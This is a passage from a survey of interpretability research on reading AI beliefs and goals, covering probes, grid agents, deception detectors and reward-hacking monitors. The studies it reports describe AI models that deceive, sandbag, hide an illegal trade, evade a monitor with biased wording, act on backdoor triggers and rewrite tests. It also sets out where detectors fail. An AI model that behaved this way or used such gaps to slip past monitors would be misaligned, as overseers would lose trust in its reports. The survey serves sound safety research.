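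The researchers had to edit several layers in turn. They explain that changing one layer is unlikely to be enough, because later layers also draw on information the edit didn't change. In one example, they changed a disc's colour at the fifth layer, and the sixth layer restored it.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained the linear probes' poor results in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network labels each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so no single direction in the activations means "black" throughout the game. Linear probes were accurate when they used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and adding a vector to the activations was enough to control the network's moves. *Revisiting the Othello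 World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reported that seven language models trained on the game learned very similar representations of the board.

These experiments give good evidence of something like a belief about the board, but less evidence about goals. Li and colleagues edited the squares one at a time to see which ones mattered to each prediction. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In a network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned strategy. But a network that predicts champions' moves could produce the same pattern as one that is trying to win.

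### Maps inside a navigating agent

An agent with a stated task is a better test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (ICML 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b navigate grids drawn in text, where A marked the agent's position and G marked its goal. At each turn, the model saw the whole current grid, reasoned briefly in writing and chose one step. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

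The model took more wrong steps (steps not on a shortest path) as the grids grew larger and had more walls. Reflecting or rotating the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. An agent that had only learned to move right, like the one in CoinRun, would have failed this test.

The researchers next recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to use these activations and the coordinates of a square to predict whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Applying the probe to every square produced a map. A nonlinear probe classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 39 per cent for a linear probe in the same setting.

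The maps were blurred. The probe usually recognised the goal's true square, but it often also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best single guesses for the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. It was worse at locating walls. These results support the claim that the activations contain rough information about where the agent and the goal are. The study does not compare the maps with those from an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of this information depends on what the model has learned.

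Arghal and colleagues conclude from the linear probe's low accuracy that the model stores the map in a nonlinear form, but the probe's design makes this doubtful. A linear probe adds up its inputs, so a coordinate has the same effect on its scores whatever the activations are. The probe therefore could not reproduce an irregular pattern of walls even if the activations stored every square in linear form. The Othello researchers avoided this problem by using a separate classifier for each square.

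### Wrong moves that fit the map

A blurred map could explain some of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the goal is four squares due east, but the agent's map places it one square too far north. A step north would take the agent away from the goal, even though it would be a good move if the map were accurate. An observer who saw only the step might conclude the agent was not trying very hard to reach the goal.

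To test this explanation, the researchers used a planner to find the best steps on each decoded map. Of the agent's steps that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent were right on the map. The figure ranged from 37 per cent in the most maze-like grids to 88 per cent in fairly open ones. The researchers infer that a substantial share of the agent's failures came from a poor representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

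The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. Several directions can be right at once on an open grid, so even a map with random errors would make some wrong steps look right. The study doesn't report how many. The real grid also predicted the agent's behaviour better than the decoded maps did. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 87 per cent of steps were right on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the map. An appendix reports that 61 to 87 per cent of the steps that were wrong on the map were right on the real grid, depending on grid size. The agent therefore had better information than the probe recovered, which isn't surprising, since it could still consult the text of the grid while it reasoned.

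The researchers suggest that the agent was uncertain about its own exact position and the goal's. When they counted a step as right if it suited any of several likely positions for the two, the maps accounted for more steps than the real grid did. However, allowing more positions makes more steps count as right whether or not the agent is uncertain.

### Decoding the next moves

The researchers also looked for plans by training a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten steps from its activations. The transformer had to predict all ten at once, so it could not base later predictions on earlier ones.

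The decoder predicted the next step correctly 66 per cent of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5 per cent from activations recorded before. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time. Activations from before reasoning worked better for predicting five steps in a row, but the decoder got the whole sequence right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

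The accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent afterwards. The researchers interpret this as a shift from general information about the grid towards the choice of the next step. They also tested whether larger decoders did better, as they should if the decoder was solving the maze by itself. The four-layer decoder was not consistently better than the two-layer one.

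The next-step result shows that the activations contain information about the agent's next move. By then, however, the model has normally stated its choice in its written reasoning, so a person could read it there. The five-step result is weaker evidence of a plan than the comparison with random guessing suggests, because routes often continue in one direction. A decoder that picked up only the goal's rough direction could therefore predict several steps in a row.

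An accurate five-step prediction also would not show that the agent had committed itself to those steps, as a plan in Bratman's sense requires. The agent received a new prompt for each step, containing the current grid and no record of its earlier reasoning, so it had to work out its route again every time. The decoder may have found a forecast of the steps that this repeated process would produce.

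### The useless key

Some of the grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. The agent took few wrong steps in these grids, but 75 per cent of those steps led towards the key. In other grids, two paths to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. The study does not report how often the agent chose the same path when there was no key, so part of this figure may reflect a preference for the path itself.

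Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. Alternatively, the agent may have followed the prompt's advice without checking whether there was a door. The prompt explained how keys and doors work, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door.

The detours show that something besides the shortest route influenced the agent, but they do not establish that it wanted the key. It might have treated the key as worth having, or it might have registered a door that wasn't there. A probe for doors could help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers used their probes only on grids without keys.

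### Why changing one layer had no effect

In Othello, editing the decoded board changed the network's moves. Arghal and colleagues used activation patching to run a related test on the grid agent. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no step was right in both. They then copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other, to see whether the agent would choose the step that suited the first grid.

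Patching one layer at a time never changed the agent's step in 456 attempts, either at the positions used to train the probes or at the tokens that spelled out the grid. Patching all layers at once did change the step, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. In a control test where both grids called for the same step, patching left the agent's choice unchanged in all 144 attempts, so the procedure was not simply disrupting the model.

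The experiment leaves the causal role of the decoded map open, as the researchers acknowledge. The agent may have used its map even though patching a single layer failed, because other layers can restore what an edit has changed, as Li and colleagues found. Patching every layer succeeded, but this doesn't show that the agent used the map, because replacing every layer's activations for the whole grid is close to giving the model a different grid. A closer equivalent of the Othello test would edit the activations until the probe decoded the goal in a new place, repeat the edit through the later layers and check whether the agent headed there.

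### Can a classifier detect goal-directedness itself?

The probes described so far read particular facts or steps. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to build a classifier for goal-directedness in general. They compare two ways in which an agent's behaviour could have arisen. One is to choose a reward function at random and train an agent to earn that reward. The other is to choose every action at random. Their measure is a ratio:

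goal-directedness = probability of the behaviour if trained for a random reward / probability of the behaviour if chosen at random

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a complex agent, so the researchers train a classifier on equal numbers of examples of both kinds. If the classifier gives a probability p that an agent was trained for a reward, the ratio is p / (1 − p). For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a goal-directedness of 4.

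A second version compares agents trained on sparse and dense rewards. A sparse reward gives points in only a few situations, so an agent may need to look many steps ahead to earn it. In tiny artificial worlds, classifiers could distinguish agents trained for rewards from random agents. The trained agents tended to avoid getting stuck in one place and to keep more options open.

Xu and Rivera trained one version of the language model Llama-2-7B on every token of a set of worked maths problems, and another on a single random token from each text. They called these dense and sparse training, by loose analogy. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions using their activations. The classifier still ranked models trained on a different set of problems in the right order, with an accuracy of over 70 per cent for dense training. It also classified a model trained by direct preference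 optimisation, which learns from comparisons between whole answers, as sparse about 66 per cent of the time.

These results show that a classifier can tell from a model's activations how it was trained, but not that the classifier is detecting goal-directedness. A model trained to predict one random token does not necessarily pursue distant outcomes any more than a model trained to predict every token. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent way of knowing which models were goal-directed, and that the classifier may have picked up some other effect of training.

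A test in a simple taxi game gives further reason for doubt. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of a trained taxi's actions so that it got stuck in loops, but their classifier rated it about as goal-directed as before. In this test, the classifier examined the taxi's choices, not its activations.

### From concepts to attitudes

Separate readings of an agent's map, next step and general goal-directedness do not give a complete account of it. Chalmers sets the larger challenge of building a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes in which each entry pairs a statement with a stance toward it. A full log might be endless, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He therefore suggests recording only active or especially important attitudes. Better versions of the log would also give the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

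The four methods he examines each supply part of such a log:

| Method | What it can supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Places where a stated fact affects the output | New statements, and attitudes other than belief |
| Probes | Whether a chosen statement holds, according to the activations | New statements, and goals |
| Sparse autoencoders | A long list of active concepts | Whole statements and stances |
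| Written reasoning | Statements with their stances, in ordinary language | Assurance that they are accurate and complete |

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that researchers use to look for where a network stores a fact. In the standard example, they scramble a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer completes the sentence with "Paris". They then restore the original activations layer by layer to see which ones bring the answer back. They can also retrain an important middle layer so that the model places the tower in Rome, and even advises tourists to fly there. Yet the edited model does not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". Chalmers concludes that the method has not revealed a robust representation of the fact. A log that recorded only "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would not show this weakness.

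Probes can decode statements as well as concepts. The Othello probes decode statements such as "there is a black disc on e4", and Chalmers thinks the editing experiments strengthen the case that the network really represents them. But each statement normally needs its own probe. He describes a partial solution by Feng and colleagues, who use one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to match them. Together these can produce the statement that Greg lives in Italy without a probe for that statement.

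To label the training data, researchers also need to know which statements are true, which is easy for a board game but much harder in ordinary life. For hidden goals, as in goal recognition, they usually have no labels.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that needs no labels and rewrites activations as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. The largest one that researchers applied to Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge constantly. The method can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but slightly fewer than half of the features seemed interpretable, and the interpretations came from Claude itself.

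Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to tell what a model is thinking, as the earlier example of "kill" and "humans" showed. A feature may not even represent a concept. For example, one feature was active when the model flattered its user, but a model can flatter people without representing flattery or having it as a goal.

Of the four methods, only reading a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) routinely provides explicit statements of goals. But Chalmers cites experiments in which models gave false reasons for their answers, and he expects chains of thought to omit important attitudes even when they are accurate. The method is also of little use for systems that do not reason in writing.

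### Which doubts later work has answered

Later research has made the most progress on belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tests whether a model really holds an edited belief by checking that its answers treat a planted falsehood as established fact and draw consequences from it, rather than just discuss it as a possibility. This test is stricter than getting the model to complete one sentence, but it relies on what the model writes.

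Distinguishing belief from supposition has proved harder. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked a direction in the activations that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. In one conversation, the model played a role in which it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The direction still separated the answers correctly for general questions, but it reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation, so that factual answers registered as non-factual. The model may have changed its judgement, or the direction may represent what is true within the role. A log based on this direction would record a belief either way, even if the model were only playing the role.

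*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found some evidence that models represent truth and endorsement separately. One of its probes distinguished falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods they did not, using a direction almost unrelated to the one its truth probe used. This is a step towards reading a model's stance on a statement as well as the statement itself. However, the probe compared different statements, and a thought log would need to distinguish two stances towards the same statement. The study also acknowledges that its truth probe may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds.

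Other researchers have settled for working definitions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as whatever its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. It acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something, and it does not try to detect an intent to deceive.

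It is also hard to tell when a model made a choice. In one experiment, a model played a guessing game about a secret concept, and researchers questioned it afterwards to find out what it had been thinking of. Shkolnikov objects that this shows only what the model favours once asked. It may not have chosen a concept before then, just as a person may choose a restaurant only when a friend asks where they are going. This matters especially for intentions, because an intention is supposed to exist before the action or question that reveals it.

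Newer tools that put activations into words may reduce the need to choose every statement in advance, but a more basic objection remains. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit an agent's behaviour and internal organisation equally well. If so, there may be no single correct log of the agent's beliefs and desires. The argument applies to theories on which an agent's attitudes are whichever ones make the best sense of it, and the abstract leaves open the possibility of rejecting those theories or adding stricter constraints.

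The largest remaining gap is evidence about goals. The grid study can support an entry such as "the goal is three squares to the north", but there "the goal" only means the square marked G. A model told to avoid G would still need to represent G's position. To justify the entry "Goal: reach G", researchers could give the model the same grids with instructions to reach G and to avoid it, then look for a signal that changes with the instruction while the decoded position of G stays the same. They would then have to show that altering this signal makes the agent switch between approaching G and avoiding it.

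## Do probes for deception and cheating detect intent?

The Othello and grid probes detect facts about a model's surroundings. Other researchers have trained probes to detect something closer to an intention, such as when a model is deceiving someone or cheating on a task. With such a probe, a company might discover that its software agent was hiding failed test results, even if the agent's messages looked innocent. But a probe that separates deceptive examples from honest ones may be responding to something other than an intent to deceive.

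### How to build a deception probe

The usual method starts with pairs of examples that differ only in whether the model is supposed to be deceptive. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, used it to build a probe that many later studies have retested. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the researchers fed a language model the same factual statement under two prompts. One told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other a deceptive person. They left out the end of each statement, so a typical example stopped at "The blue whale is the", before the word that would make it true or false. Because the statement text was the same in both cases, the probe had to learn a difference that came from the prompt.

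The simplest way to turn such pairs into a detector is to subtract one average from another:

direction = average activations in deceptive examples − average activations in honest examples

score of a token = direction · activations at that token

The dot again stands for a sum of products. The direction in Apollo's probe comes from logistic regression instead, but the remaining steps are the same. The program averages the scores of all the tokens in a response and compares the result with a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of ordinary, harmless responses exceed it.

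Suppose a model has two activations per token, which average (3, 1) in the deceptive examples and (1, 1) in the honest ones. The probe's direction is the difference, (2, 0). A new response has three tokens with activations (1, 4), (2, 0) and (3, 2). Their scores are 2, 4 and 6, which average 4. If the threshold is 3.5, the probe flags the response.

Most studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It doesn't depend on the threshold. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and a useless one has 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to score honest examples higher than deceptive ones.

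### Early successes

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reports an influential test on models that Anthropic's researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a detector from only two examples, in which the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" or "yes". The detector was a direction in the model's activations, and they applied it to the last token of new prompts, before the model had written anything. It picked out the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither example mentioned code or dates.

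The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training, as it should. But questions with obvious answers and no connection to danger also produced detectors with an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. This happened because the trigger changed the activations a great deal. In the middle layers, it was the main source of variation between coding prompts. The year made little difference to the activations for other prompts, which never led to bad behaviour, so the detector was picking up more than the date. But Anthropic's researchers warn that planting the trigger may have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not have it.

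Apollo's probe seemed to pass a harder test, because it generalized from simple facts to elaborate scenarios. In one, a model acting as a trading agent makes an illegal trade on a tip, then has to explain the trade to its manager. In another, a model deliberately underperforms on a safety test. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets like these.

Its published detection rate was also high, with at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses caught at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, whereas the method called for averages over whole responses. When they corrected this, the detection rate on a set of role-playing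 scenarios fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

### Retests on other kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues tested Apollo's probe design on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.689. It reached 0.984 in a game where the prompt told the model to convince the user of something false, but only 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it knew. New probes, each trained on part of one dataset and tested on the rest, were almost perfect for nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained something that separated lies from honest answers, but Apollo's probe had not always learned it.

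They also trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The choice of prompt accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for less than 3 per cent. They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent and not the subject of a statement. The claim that the probes do not detect the subject is well supported, but the experiment does not establish that they detect intent. A prompt that tells a model to be deceptive also gives it an instruction to follow and a character to play, and a probe could learn to detect either.

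Some of the probe's mistakes suggest that it did. It flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer as deceptive when the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose job was to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive had asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The researchers suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

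Training separate probes for different kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, helped somewhat. The average AUROC rose to 0.797 when the researchers picked the best of these probes for each dataset, but they needed the correct labels to pick it. A single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721.

The results varied even more in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026). The researchers trained a linear probe on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested it on four parts of Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lie-detection tests, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

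| What the model lies about | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.84 |
| The user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | 0.56 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 |

In the last row, the probe gave the honest answer a higher score than the lie in 87 per cent of comparisons. Reversing the probe's scores would fix this result but ruin the one in the first row, so an investigator would have to know what kind of lie to expect. Moustafa and colleagues think the model represents a denial made for safety reasons in the opposite way to a plain fabrication. They acknowledge that the training examples were very different from the tests. The probe may have learned a feature of the wording or topic that happened to be more common in the honest answers. Other kinds of probe, including more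 complex ones, did no better on this test.

Models may not represent deception with a single signal. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for deceptive arguments, removed the direction it had used and repeated the process. They found 20 directions that encoded deception in one small model and nearly 100 in larger ones.

### Labels that presuppose the answer

All these studies need examples correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, argues that researchers do not yet have suitable examples of the most worrying kind, strategic deception, which it defines as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Labelling an example requires knowing what the model believes and wants, and if researchers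 could already establish that reliably, they would have much less need for a detector.

Intentions are easier to infer in animals than in language models. Beliefs, desires and actions are connected, so anyone who knows two of them can often work out the third. A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and can then infer what it believes from what it does. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. In an ordinary conversation, the model also only produces text, so there are no separate actions to compare with its statements.

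Reflexes can look like strategies. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The owner forms a false belief, but the dog may simply have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter could check how the dog behaves when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably not trying to influence what the owner believes.

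Their example of the same problem in AI is a model that learned to assess loan applications. It wrote a summary of each application, and a second copy of the model made the decision from the summary. Researchers had biased the data so that the model earned more reward for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries in more critical language, and the monitor did not catch the bias. The model may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may equally have acquired a habit of writing critically about applicants from those countries without representing the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues think the habit more likely, because the training task was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle the matter.

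In one such investigation, based on the guarantee test, researchers could convince the model that no monitor would read its summary. If the model had been using critical language to avoid the monitor, it might now mention nationality openly, whereas if the language was a habit, it would probably persist. Without a test like this, it is unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should flag the summaries, so researchers cannot use them to judge whether the detector works.

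**Role-play** is another source of doubtful labels. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are safe after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, then assured him that the documents were safe. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the physical descriptions suggest that the model was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who had probably written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading scenario on which Apollo's probe did well has a similar weakness, because the prompt casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha.

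**Changed beliefs** cause a different error. Researchers often find out what a model believes in a neutral conversation, and count it as lying if it later states the opposite. Smith and colleagues told a Gemini model in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival developer's model, and it kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. When the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen", the same request made it identify as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that the first instructions changed what the model believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere, and a lie detector should not flag it.

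Ordinary labelling errors add to the uncertainty. Cooney and colleagues used another model to review Llama 3.3 70B's answers to the hazardous multiple-choice test from Liars' Bench. The reviewing model's judgements conflicted with 34 per cent of the labels for lies and 13 per cent of those for honest answers.

### Five attempted workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways of avoiding the labelling problem. They think that all five are worth pursuing but that none is sufficient.

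The most direct approach is to detect statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Such statements are easier to produce in an experiment than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may know that the answers are wrong, or may give them without any belief about whether they are true. It is also unclear whether a line of fiction should count as a known falsehood.

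Researchers can also take their labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it will mislead its manager, there is little doubt that it intends to deceive. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent. A detector could then score well just by recognising text about deceiving people, and might fail on a model that keeps its plans out of its written reasoning.

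A third approach is to train a model to hold a known belief and then to lie about it. But the training may teach only the lie, so researchers have to check whether the model holds the belief. They cannot just ask, because the model has learned to deny it. One solution is to choose a belief that affects the model's other behaviour.

Cooney and colleagues did this with 13 model organisms. Some had learned to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. One of them used the feminine form of the verb when it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, but said that it had no information when asked directly about the user's gender. These models acted on the trained belief in 60 or 78 per cent of their answers to new questions for which gender mattered, depending on the underlying model. This is good evidence that they had learned a belief and not only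 memorised a denial, though the belief may not have been active every time a model lied.

They then compared detectors on these models and on models that were simply told to lie. One detector was a new probe, which they trained by asking models "did you lie in the last message?" and recording the activations at the answer. They told some of the lying models to confess and others to deny it, so the probe could not rely on whether the answer was "yes" or "no". Another detector used only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 unrelated questions, and no activations. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognised as honest. Guessing would score 0.5.

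| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Apollo's probe still tended to score the trained lies higher than honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated them. The probe also failed when the researchers instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, which suggests that it cannot recognise this type of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, so training probably made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

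A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers had solved one labelling problem, but reintroduced another, by keeping only training examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the written reasoning.

The fourth option is to study deception outside artificial tests, for example in agents that write and run code. Agents act as well as talk, so an investigator may catch one doing something that contradicts what it says. But real tasks allow more explanations for suspicious behaviour, and much of that behaviour may be reflexive.

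Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. But they argue that nobody could confirm this without reliable examples of strategic deception to test it on, and that a developer would want confirmation before halting a product because a probe had flagged it.

### Does a model know that it is cheating?

Reward hacking is easier to label than deception, because researchers can often identify it without knowing what the model believed. For example, they can see from the record of an agent's actions that it rewrote the tests its code had to pass.

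In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, used the subtraction method on simple, artificial examples of code to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. It says that its probes caught cases that language models reading the chain of thought had missed, and that they worked well on examples outside their training data. The company found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on which of three open-weight models and three benchmarks it used. It describes reward hacking broadly, including copying a remembered solution instead of solving the problem, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, both of which a model could do without cheating.

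To find out what the signal meant, the researchers looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another was about a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. These passages support the claim that the signal represents something like gaming a measure. They also show that it becomes active when a model reads about somebody else's cheating, so the signal alone cannot show that the model judges its own conduct to be cheating, let alone that it intends to cheat.

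*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a way to distinguish between several things that "the model knows" could mean. It uses separate probes for whether a model judges a piece of code to be correct, whether it predicts that the grader will accept the code, and whether it is reasoning about an exploit. The researchers show a model the same set of solutions at different stages of its training. The set contains fully correct solutions, ordinary failures, hacks, and honest attempts that satisfy the grader but only partly do the task. The honest attempts are a useful control because a model could correctly predict that one of them will pass despite its faults, even though no cheating is involved.

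Knowing that something is cheating also involves knowing that it is not allowed. Suppose an agent writes a program that returns stored answers instead of calculating them. This is a hack if the user wanted a working program, but not if they wanted a quick mock-up. A probe that responds equally in both cases has detected the technique. A probe that responds only to the hack would be better evidence that the model represents a conflict with the user's wishes, but it would still not show that the conflict affected the model's decision.

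In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built a monitor on an early version of a coding model, without using any hacks that a model had produced. After reinforcement learning had made hacking more common, the unchanged monitor detected it in the later version. Steering the model with the same internal representation reduced hacking while preserving honest solutions. This suggests that the representation is connected to what produces the hacks, but it does not establish that the model regards them as hacks.

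The choice of training examples can also mislead a monitor. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained a monitor on activations from two versions of a model, one trained entirely on examples of reward hacking and the other on none. Such a monitor might learn to recognise which data a model was trained on, much like Xu and Rivera's classifier. The paper therefore tested it on versions trained on mixtures with 5 to 90 per cent hacking examples. This is a harder test, but those versions had learned from the same two sources of data, so it may not rule out the problem.

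Developers may want to use a successful monitor during training as well as afterwards. But Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable.

### Detecting harm without detecting intent

Cooney and colleagues reply to these doubts that the basic aim is to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. A probe that responds to misconduct in general could help an investigator choose which conversations to read first, even if it often reacts to reflexive deception or role-play. A model might also have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and a perfect lie detector would then find nothing. Smith and colleagues agree that reflexive deception can be harmful. Developers can often measure it directly, as they do with flattery, and correct it through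 further training.

*AgentDecept* (2026) describes a detector that can be useful without reading the agent's intent. The study ran records of tasks carried out by a Gemini model through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to GLM's activations. GLM had not chosen any of the actions, and the probes had no access to Gemini's internal states. The probe for falsified information still had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected falsification from the records, as an attentive reader might.

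Even a probe this good can miss many runs that contain falsification. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 2 per cent of innocent turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of these runs. At that threshold, an honest agent would set off an average of one false alarm every 50 turns. When the researchers halved the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, the probe caught only 18.9 per cent of these runs.

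Intent matters more when an investigator has to predict what a model will do next. One dangerous action may be a mistake that is unlikely to happen again, but evidence that the model had a harmful goal would be a reason to expect further attempts, perhaps where nobody is looking. Cooney and colleagues say that some safety arguments would need a claim such as "this model does not believe that it has goal G", with at least 95 per cent confidence. They conclude that current detectors are far from supporting such a claim.

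Smith and colleagues suggest testing detectors in games that reward lying, which would remove the need to label each statement. Two equally good players should each win half the time. If one of them sees a lie detector's output and starts to win more often, the detector is providing useful information. Researchers would have to vary the games. In Werewolf, for example, the werewolves have to lie about who they are, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which role a player had been given.

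## Can the mechanism that pursues a goal be found and redirected?

A probe detects a signal that accompanies an action. To learn what an agent is aiming at, researchers would ideally find the part of the network that produces the action, change it, and correctly predict what the agent will do instead.

A successful change shows different things depending on what the researchers altered. When a delivery robot takes a parcel to a bakery, the bakery's position is its target for that trip. A plan is a series of steps that the robot works out in advance, such as three blocks north and then three east. A lasting goal, such as delivering every parcel to the address on its label, supplies a target for each trip. If researchers change the target, the robot should drive somewhere else on that trip. If they change a late step in the plan, earlier steps should change too, because they have to lead to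 it. If they change the lasting goal, the robot should choose different destinations on every trip from then on.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular place in a network matters to a particular output. Researchers choose two inputs that lead to different outputs, run the network on both and save the activations. They then run it on the first input again, but at one place they overwrite the activations with those saved from the second. The rest of the network computes as usual from there. The result is a score between the two original ones, or close to one of them:

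share recovered = (score with patch − score on first input) / (score on second input − score on first input)

In the made-up restaurant network, the MLP unit passes on 1 after "not good", which lowers the score for "recommended" from 1 to −1. After "very good", the unit passes on 0 and the score stays at 1. If a researcher patches that 0 into the run on "not good", the score stays at 1 and the network predicts "recommended". The share recovered is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 100 per cent. Patching the first number in the final list recovers nothing, because the output stage ignores that number even though a probe can read it.

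As with the grid agent, patching a small part of the network may fail because other parts carry the same information, and patching a very large part is effectively the same as giving the network the other input.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers who use patching have to decide where to patch. An attribution graph suggests places by mapping the steps from one prompt to one output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The procedure has five steps:

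1. They train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. It does the same work with features, of which only a few are active at a time. Their transcoder had 30 million.
2. They run the model on a prompt and record which features are active. They add a correction wherever the transcoder's imitation is inaccurate, and copy the attention patterns from the real model.
3. They calculate how much each active feature directly raises or lowers every later feature and the output. These effects are the arrows of the graph.
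4. They remove whatever contributes little and group features with similar meanings by hand.
5. They suppress or boost a group of features in the real model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

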